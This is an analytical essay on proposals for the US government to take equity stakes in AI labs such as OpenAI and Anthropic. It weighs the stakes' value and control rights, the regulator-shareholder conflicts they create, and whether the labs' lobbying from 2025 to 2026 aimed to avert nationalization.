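Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026, so 5 percent of the company was worth $42.6 billion. Five percent of Anthropic was worth $48.25 billion at its early July valuation. Together, the two stakes came to about $91 billion, before counting Google, Meta or xAI.

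The $42.6 billion is about $125 for each of roughly 340 million Americans. If a fund kept the shares and paid out 5 percent of their value each year, as Sanders's bill would require of his fund, each person would get about $6 a year. Sanders estimated that his fund would be worth $7 trillion and pay each person more than $1,000. But his estimate implies that the companies he would tax are worth about $14 trillion. OpenAI and Anthropic together were worth about $1.8 trillion, so most of the money would have to come from larger technology companies.

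Even the $6 might be hard to pay. OpenAI was losing money, and unprofitable companies rarely pay dividends, so a fund would have to sell some of its shares each year to raise cash. The government would also need a way to distribute the money. Income from federal shareholdings goes back to the government with no designated use, and Fortune found no program that would direct it to people harmed by AI. A payment to every household would almost certainly need a law, and Deutscher reports that accepting the stakes might need one too.

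A donation would also come at the expense of OpenAI's owners. The company could issue new shares without spending cash, but every existing shareholder would then own a smaller part of it. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, is one of those shareholders, and its stake was worth about $130 billion in October 2025. Some of the gift to the public would therefore come from a charity that already exists to benefit the public.

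### What the shares would control

| Holding | Income | Votes | Board seats | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent of OpenAI in ordinary shares | Any dividends, and gains on sale | About 5 percent | None by right | None |
| The government's stake of about 10 percent in Intel | Any dividends, and gains on sale | Pledged to support Intel's board on most matters | None | None |
| The golden share in U.S. Steel | None | None on ordinary matters | One | Over plant closures and certain other decisions |
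| Half of each company under Sanders's plan | Half of any dividends, and gains on sale | Half | Half | In effect, yes |

An ordinary 5 percent stake would give the government almost no control over OpenAI. Bret Taylor confirmed in *Built to benefit everyone* that the nonprofit remained in control after the company's 2025 reorganization. The nonprofit appoints the company's directors, so a government with 5 percent of the shares could not elect any. A larger stake need not bring more influence. The government became Intel's largest shareholder and still gave up most of its freedom to vote against the board.

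The shares would give the government an unusual legal right to sue OpenAI's directors over the company's mission. OpenAI is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Under Delaware law, shareholders who own at least 2 percent of such a company can sue if they think the directors have failed to do this, and the threshold is lower for a company listed on a stock exchange. The government would probably lose such a suit, because the law protects directors who make an informed and disinterested decision that a reasonable person could defend.

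A golden share would matter far more. U.S. Steel gave the government one to win approval for its merger with Nippon Steel. A golden share in a lab might let the government veto the release of a new model, a sale to foreign owners or a move abroad. Deutscher found it unclear whether officials would ask AI companies for one.

Sanders wants control as well as income. With half the votes and half the board seats, public representatives could block a decision but not force one through alone. In a deadlock, the company would keep doing what it was already doing, which might be a problem if they wanted it to stop.

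### The state as regulator and shareholder

A government that owns part of a company gains when the company does well, and it also decides when the company's products are too dangerous to sell. Critics in Tech Times called this a structural conflict of interest. If a government delay cut OpenAI's value by 2 percent, or about $17 billion, the government would lose $852 million on a 5 percent stake and about $8.5 billion if it owned half the company.

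But the government already has a financial interest in profitable labs. It collects up to $21 in tax on every $100 of corporate profit, while a 5 percent shareholder's portion of the rest is only about $4. If tax revenue doesn't stop officials from regulating companies, a small stake might not either.

But the corporate tax applies to every profitable company, so it gives officials no reason to favor one lab over another. If the government owned shares in OpenAI and none in Anthropic, every restriction on Anthropic would look suspicious, even if officials imposed it for good reasons. Equal stakes in all the large labs would remove that suspicion, but the government would then benefit from protecting those labs against start-ups and free models.

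Separating the two jobs would help. An independent fund could hold the shares and have no contact with the people who test models. The administration has not organized its existing stakes this way. The Council on Foreign Relations counts 17 of the deals under the Commerce Department, which also houses CAISI and imposed the export controls on Anthropic's models. If Commerce held the AI shares too, one cabinet secretary would oversee the investment, the safety tests and the export controls.

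Supporters of a stake see some of this influence as a benefit because it would give the government leverage over how companies deploy powerful systems. That argument is weak for an ordinary 5 percent holding, which creates the financial conflict of interest but gives the government hardly any control. A golden share carries a veto and no financial interest, so it would be a better way to restrain a lab, as would an ordinary law.

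### Why OpenAI might offer a share

Altman's stated reason is that the public should share in AI's gains. The timing supports him to some extent. He pitched the idea in early 2025, before the government took its Intel stake and more than a year before Sanders demanded half the company, so it can't have begun as a response to either. Giving the shares to the government also makes sense if he wants every citizen to benefit and every large lab to contribute, since no charity could arrange that. But OpenAI could have started sharing its gains without waiting for the White House, for example through a public trust, and it had not done so.

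The Financial Times, quoted in Universal Asset Owners' *The State Buys In*, gave a more political explanation, that OpenAI meant the offer to "secure good relations with the administration and address political blowback." Intel is an encouraging precedent for a company in this position. In August 2025, Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive resign. Two weeks later, the government had a stake in Intel and Trump was praising the chief executive. OpenAI also made its offer during talks on regulation, just after the government had asked it to limit the release of GPT-5.6.

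Anthropic's experience suggests that this protection may not be worth a 5 percent stake. The Commerce Department lifted the export controls on Anthropic's models around the start of July, although the company had offered no shares, and by October the White House was announcing Anthropic's contribution to the Genesis Mission. Government contracts would be an even worse reason to give up the stake, which was worth more than 200 times the $200 million ceiling on OpenAI's 2025 Pentagon agreement.

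Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations doubts that OpenAI's finances are as strong as they look. His doubts suggest another way a gift of shares could benefit the company, because officials who held $42.6 billion of its shares on behalf of voters would find it harder to let it fail. They would have no legal duty to rescue OpenAI, but lenders might expect them to try, and so might charge it lower interest. The gift could then provide a weak version of the backstop that Altman had said he didn't want. No public evidence shows that OpenAI had this in mind.

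OpenAI may instead have made the offer to avoid being forced to give up more later. A law that took half the company would cost its shareholders about ten times as much as the gift, so the gift would pay for itself if it made such a law roughly ten percentage points less likely. In the summer of 2026, Sanders's bill probably had less than a 10 percent chance of passing a Republican Congress, so fear of that bill alone can't justify the offer. A demand for 20 percent of the company might have been more likely, but the gift would have to reduce that risk by about 25 percentage points to pay for itself.

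The government might not settle for 5 percent, either. Universal Asset Owners notes that Trump said of the Intel deal that he "should have asked for more." The Fulcrum argues that 5 percent is too little and that the White House should insist on a bigger stake. Sanders had already used OpenAI's wealth fund proposal to argue for taking half. Accepting a donation would not stop Congress from taxing the rest of the shares later, and OpenAI could not get back what it had given. A lab that offers ownership to avoid a larger claim faces a severe form of the commitment problem, because it gives up the shares at the start and no president can bind a later Congress.

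## Whether the labs were bargaining about nationalization

A lab that offers the government 5 percent of its shares may be trying to keep the rest. Much of what the leading labs did in Washington from late 2024 can also be read as an attempt to get good terms from a state that might otherwise take them over. This reading rests on three claims: the labs traded cooperation for favorable terms, they did so because they expected deeper state involvement, and they wanted to avoid nationalization in particular. Some of these claims could be true without the others, since a lab might offer a trade without expecting a takeover, or might expect much more state involvement and welcome it.

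Showing that a trade took place is fairly easy, because an offer that makes one thing conditional on another is enough evidence. OpenAI made such an offer when it proposed testing in return for preemption. Anthropic and Google did not, although Anthropic later bargained hard with the Pentagon over use restrictions.

Showing that a lab expected deeper state involvement would require a forecast it made at the time, or conduct that makes little sense without such a forecast. Showing that it had nationalization in mind would require more specific evidence, such as an internal document that discusses a takeover, or a request for a term that protects against little besides a takeover (for example, a limit on the president's power to direct the lab's work).

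### What executives have said

The most direct statements came from Sam Altman on February 28, 2026, when he took questions from the public on X. OpenAI had signed its Pentagon agreement the day before, and Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic on February 24. Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* reports that Altman sensed the threat of nationalization "behind a lot of the questions." He said he had "of course" thought about it, and that it had long seemed to him that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project." AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

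Altman added that nationalization didn't seem "super likely on the current trajectory," but that a close partnership between governments and AI companies was "super important." The remarks show that he had considered state control before that week and preferred a partnership to a takeover of the existing companies, but not that he sought the partnership to prevent a takeover. He also thought a government project might have been better, which doesn't fit well with the idea that he was trying to keep the state out.

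Even an unlikely takeover could matter to a company worth $852 billion. If there were a 2 percent chance of a takeover that would cost shareholders half the value of their shares, avoiding it would be worth about $8.5 billion to them. Altman's doubts that nationalization was likely therefore don't rule out a desire to avoid it as a motive.

In the same session, someone asked OpenAI's Katrina Mulligan whether the company's contracts would oblige it to give the Pentagon access to an AGI. She answered, "No," and said, "We control which models we deploy." OpenAI evidently valued the right to withhold a future model, but a supplier would normally want that right even if it had never thought about nationalization. Semafor reports that Altman also denied that the government had threatened OpenAI into the deal.

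Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, a software company with large military contracts, drew a much clearer connection between cooperation and ownership. At a conference held by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz in early March, he said that Silicon Valley was foolish if it thought it could take away white-collar jobs and refuse to help the military without being nationalized. Elon Musk replied, "Good point," according to Wilkins in *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*. Karp doesn't run a frontier lab, and his company benefits when other technology firms work with the Pentagon. His warning was also partly about job losses, and a defense contract does nothing to calm people who have lost their jobs.

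By June, Karp was saying he had warned the "titans of this world" for six months that the government would nationalize them. If that is accurate, some technology executives heard the warning around December 2025, before the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic became public. But Lichtenberg also quotes Karp's complaint that too many of his peers were "chill" about the danger and assumed that America would never do it. If Karp was right, many executives were not acting on a fear of nationalization even in 2026. They also seem to have been unprepared for the president's interest in shareholdings. According to Axios' *Trump* (2026), he "surprised tech CEOs" when he began pushing the idea that June.

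Dario Amodei has objected to complete control of AI by either companies or governments. In a November 2025 television interview, he called for more regulation and for leaving fewer decisions to the heads of AI companies (Rogelberg 2026, *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*). He said this before his company's dispute with the Pentagon became public, so he didn't invent the position to defend himself. In March 2026, during the dispute, he said AI was too powerful for private firms or governments to control fully, according to *An interview with Dario Amodei*.

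A Bloomberg interviewer later asked Amodei why the government wouldn't take over Anthropic. According to TweakTown's *Anthropic's CEO confirms he can be fired as CEO*, Amodei said that governments had built or helped build almost every earlier major technology, and that he wouldn't have chosen to leave AI mainly to private companies. He opposed a complete takeover because he was also afraid of what governments might do with AI. He preferred outside checks on the companies, and gave the example of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that can appoint and remove most of the company's directors.

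Musk was more reluctant to involve the state. In July 2026 he proposed that the leading labs review each other's models before release, with the government stepping in only as a last resort (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*). This would keep the release decision with the companies, but it was a public proposal about testing, so it is weak evidence of why xAI sold to the Pentagon. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, seems not to have commented publicly on nationalization during these months.

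### What the labs asked for in 2025

OpenAI's January 2025 blueprint and the March submissions from OpenAI and Anthropic on the AI Action Plan do not mention nationalizing American labs. The idea was familiar by then. Aschenbrenner had predicted a state-led project the year before, and Kevin Roose, a technology journalist whom Wilkins quotes, says that serious people had been discussing the threat for several years. The labs could therefore have raised it, but they had a good reason not to, since telling the White House that they feared a takeover might have given officials the idea.

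The terms the labs requested are more informative, because a lab could have sought protection from nationalization without using the word. Neither lab asked Congress to narrow the Defense Production Act or asked the government to promise not to demand its model weights. OpenAI asked the government to use the Act to speed up deliveries of power equipment. It also proposed custom models whose weights agencies would probably hold, although a lab preparing for a takeover should have been most reluctant to share weights.

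Amodei's essay of June 10, 2026, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, comes closer to what a lab would request if it were bargaining about nationalization. He argued that the government should be able to block a dangerous model, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an unsafe aircraft. But he wanted the law to limit this power to four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. He also wanted protection against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions. Such a law would give the state more control, but labs would know the limits of that control in advance.

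After its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic had good reason to want such limits. Amodei did not mention a takeover in the essay, and he left room for much heavier intervention. He wrote that the most powerful systems might soon resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" more than aircraft, and that the law might then have to go further. American law reserved ownership of such nuclear materials to the government until 1964, so the comparison would be surprising if his main aim were to keep the state from owning AI.

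There is better evidence that Altman was thinking about public ownership when OpenAI wrote its 2025 proposals. NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants* reports that he first suggested a government stake to Trump in early 2025. The report relies on anonymous sources, two of whom described Altman's part in the talks. They said the more recent discussions were meant to spread AI's economic benefits. Inviting the government to become a part owner could have been a way to avoid full government ownership, or it could equally have been a way to spread those benefits, as OpenAI told officials.

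The evidence that Anthropic expected more state involvement is stronger than the evidence that it feared a takeover. Amodei wrote in the June essay that he and others had "strongly suspected" AI would reshape policy as nuclear weapons had reshaped geopolitics. He said that safety advocates, including Anthropic, had supported modest measures such as transparency laws partly to prepare for a faster response later. He was writing in hindsight, but his account matches Anthropic's March 2025 request for testing capacity and its suggestion that testing might have to become compulsory. In 2025, Anthropic probably expected deeper state involvement, and it was asking for some of it.

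### Other explanations

At least five other motives could have produced much of the same conduct. The table compares what one would expect to see under each of them and under the nationalization reading.

| Motive | When labs would cooperate | What they would ask for | Which labs would do most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lobbying | Around elections, bills and requests for comment | Lighter rules, subsidies and rules that hurt rivals | Each lab, on whatever suits its own business |
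| Revenue | When agencies are ready to buy | Faster purchasing and large contracts, with few restrictions on use | Labs that most need the money |
| Competition with China | After Chinese advances | Chip controls, electricity and protection for model weights | All American labs, to a similar degree |
| Belief that safety needs the state | As models become dangerous, whoever is president | Expert testers, secret intelligence and eventually binding rules | Labs most worried about their own models |
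| Fear of a hostile administration | After the 2024 election and after each threat | Good personal relations and protection from punishment | Labs on the worst terms with the White House |
| Avoiding nationalization | Before the state gains the means to take over | Lasting limits on what the state can demand or seize | Labs with models the state can't get elsewhere |

Ordinary lobbying explains the early documents well. OpenAI's blueprint came out just before Trump's inauguration, and both labs' March submissions answered a public request for comment. Their requests also suited their businesses. OpenAI asked for faster security approval, and Anthropic asked for purchasing rules that would reward its spending on security. When Amodei called for stricter rules in June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted accusations that Anthropic was trying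 "to lock in its own dominance." Large companies often support rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow.

A lab that feared nationalization would also have to lobby, so "ordinary lobbying" is an alternative explanation only if the labs would have asked for the same things without expecting the state to take control. They probably would have asked for faster purchasing, preemption and tax credits, which companies in many industries request in some form. Altman would have been less likely to suggest a government stake, because companies rarely offer the public their shares.

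If the labs mainly wanted money, the ones that needed it most should have accepted the state's terms most readily. This fits OpenAI and Anthropic fairly well. Lichtenberg reports that OpenAI expected to lose $14 billion in 2026, while Anthropic was heading for its first profitable quarter. OpenAI accepted the "all lawful purposes" term in February, and Anthropic refused it. But Google, which is highly profitable, appears to have resisted the Pentagon less than Anthropic did, so financial need can't be the whole explanation.

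Anthropic's growth came mainly from private customers. In a late 2025 statement on American AI leadership, Amodei said its revenue had grown in nine months from a rate of $1 billion a year to $7 billion, and that there were products it wouldn't build even if they made money. Its record gives the second claim some support. *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) reports his saying that cutting off customers in China cost several hundred million dollars, a significant share of revenue at the time. Refusing the Pentagon's terms put far more revenue at risk. A company can profit from a reputation for principle, but Anthropic could hardly have counted on gaining enough customers to cover the billions it expected to lose.

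Competition with China appears in nearly everything the labs sent to Washington. DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, and both labs' March submissions used it to argue for urgent action. But OpenAI had published its voluntary testing proposal a week before that release, so R1 can't have prompted it. Anthropic gave stronger evidence that its concern was sincere by supporting controls on chip exports while it depended on chipmakers that opposed them. OpenAI's position has been more flexible. The Cairo Review notes that Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, suggested in 2026 that the United States could build a global system for overseeing AI that might include China.

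Rivalry with China also can't explain the dispute over use restrictions. A lab that cared only about American military superiority would have given the Pentagon whatever it wanted. Anthropic wanted both to help the military and to limit it, and concern about China wouldn't lead it to protect Americans from surveillance by their own government.

The belief that safety needs government capacity explains the timing better. Anthropic began its nuclear safety work under Biden, when it and OpenAI also signed their testing agreements. It also explains why Anthropic asked for testers without demanding anything in exchange, and why Anthropic called for stricter rules as its models became more capable.

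This explanation fits OpenAI poorly. Altman asked Congress for licensing in 2023, when models were far weaker. By mid-2026 he was urging Congress to fund testing instead of requiring approvals, according to The Next Web's *US officials have discussed taking government stakes in AI companies*. If safety had been the main reason for OpenAI's approach to the state, one would expect its requests to have become stricter over those three years. Anthropic's requests also have limits. *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026) criticizes an Anthropic-backed bill for letting regulators block a model only above a threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Ackerman is not neutral, since he wants the government to seize the labs without paying their owners. But a company that sincerely wants regulation may still prefer rules that let it keep operating.

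Fear of the administration explains some of what the labs wrote after the 2024 election. OpenAI moved away from its earlier emphasis on regulation. In a late 2025 statement, Amodei praised Vice President JD Vance's comments on AI and said that Anthropic and the administration wanted the same thing. In its prospectus a year later, Anthropic warned investors that its views on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*).

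But this explanation doesn't fit the differences between the labs. Anthropic had the most to fear from the White House, yet it opposed the moratorium on state AI laws, supported California's law and publicly refused Hegseth's demand. Its president, Daniela Amodei, describes its national security work as a commitment from "day one" in *Daniela Amodei on national security*. Executives often make such claims, but the work did begin under Biden. OpenAI was on much better terms with Trump but still made him the more generous offer.

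OpenAI may have been more worried about voters. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, told NOTUS that the talks about shares showed the companies' fear of public scrutiny and regulation. He wanted the government to take half their stock, so he had a reason to portray them as desperate. But Trump himself said that if Americans shared in AI's success, "they're going to like it better" (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). Public anger could lead to higher taxes, stricter rules or local bans on data centers as well as nationalization, and a gift of shares might help against all of them.

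The labs seem to have had different main motives. Anthropic's conduct is easiest to explain by a belief that AI safety requires state involvement, concern about China, and ordinary commercial interest. OpenAI's looks more like lobbying for growth, although Altman's long-standing interest in public ownership fits that explanation least well. The possibility of nationalization may also have influenced either company, but nothing either did in 2025 clearly requires that explanation.

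The case is somewhat stronger for 2026. By then the Pentagon had threatened compulsion, the government owned shares in many companies, and it had considered taking over Spirit Airlines, as Fortune (2026) reports. The Cairo Review notes that a draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn referred to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence. A lab that ignored nationalization in early 2025 would have had good reason to consider it a year later. The journalist Casey Newton, whom Wilkins also quotes, suggested that Altman didn't want nationalization and that an OpenAI deal that included some protections for Americans and was open to other labs might ease the pressure on the industry. This is a plausible guess about the February agreement, but Newton was interpreting Altman's conduct from outside.

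### Why public statements are weak evidence of motive

The labs wrote their 2025 filings to persuade the White House, so they had an incentive to present what they wanted as good for the country. A reference to China in such a document may show only that the lab thought officials cared about China. Essays by executives have the same problem. Lawfare advises policymakers to take Amodei's views seriously but with some skepticism, because his company's rising value may affect his analysis. An analysis from Fudan University similarly looks for the commercial and political interests behind Anthropic's policy positions. But a company can profit from a policy and also believe in it, and evidence that it profits doesn't show which motive mattered more.

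Silence is also hard to interpret. A lab that feared nationalization might not mention it, but neither would a lab that had never considered it. If silence counted as evidence of fear, no filing could count against the claim that labs were afraid. Silence therefore deserves little weight either way. It is more useful to look at whether labs made sacrifices, such as giving up money for legal protection or withholding their weights.

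A company preparing to sell shares has a different reason to be candid, because investors can sue it for leaving an important risk out of its prospectus. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic warned investors about threats including the Pentagon and its own chief executive's reputation. But Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, suggests that the prospectus may have missed the risk of government seizure. He argues that the government might pay far less for the company than the $1.4 trillion valuation Anthropic was seeking.

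If the prospectus does leave this out, Anthropic's lawyers probably did not think a seizure was likely enough to need its own warning, which is modest evidence that the company was not planning around one. But the lawyers may have thought broader warnings about government action covered it, or the company may not have wanted to alarm buyers. A prospectus from late 2026 is also weak evidence of what executives expected in early 2025.

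The same gap in time affects the executives' remarks. Altman spoke about nationalization in answer to questions, just after the Pentagon had threatened to compel a competitor. He was also defending an unpopular contract, so he had a reason to present partnership as the moderate choice. His phrase "for a long time" suggests he had held the belief for years, but people tend to think they expected something once it has become obvious.

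Private conversations could change this account considerably. Altman's suggestion to Trump went unreported for more than a year, and other executives may have had similar talks that are still unreported. In June 2026, Trump said of the AI companies, "I have spoken to all of them," although NOTUS's source said Anthropic was not discussing a transfer of shares. Both statements can be true if Trump discussed other matters with Anthropic, but outsiders can't check whether he did.

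The most useful records would be the labs' board minutes and internal strategy papers from late 2024 to March 2025. A memo ranking the threats to OpenAI could show whether a takeover came above or below state laws, an electricity shortage and DeepSeek. Earlier drafts of the March submissions would show whether anyone had requested protection against seizure and then cut the request. Legal advice on the Defense Production Act would also help, particularly its date. If a lab first asked for such advice after Hegseth's threat, it probably wasn't bargaining about compulsion a year earlier.

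Some records may come out through lawsuits. The emails between Emil Michael and Amodei became public this way, but they began only in December 2025, so they don't show why Anthropic sought closer ties. Notes of Altman's early conversations with Trump, if anyone kept them, would be more helpful. The public generally can't request a president's records until five years after he leaves office, which for Trump means 2034.
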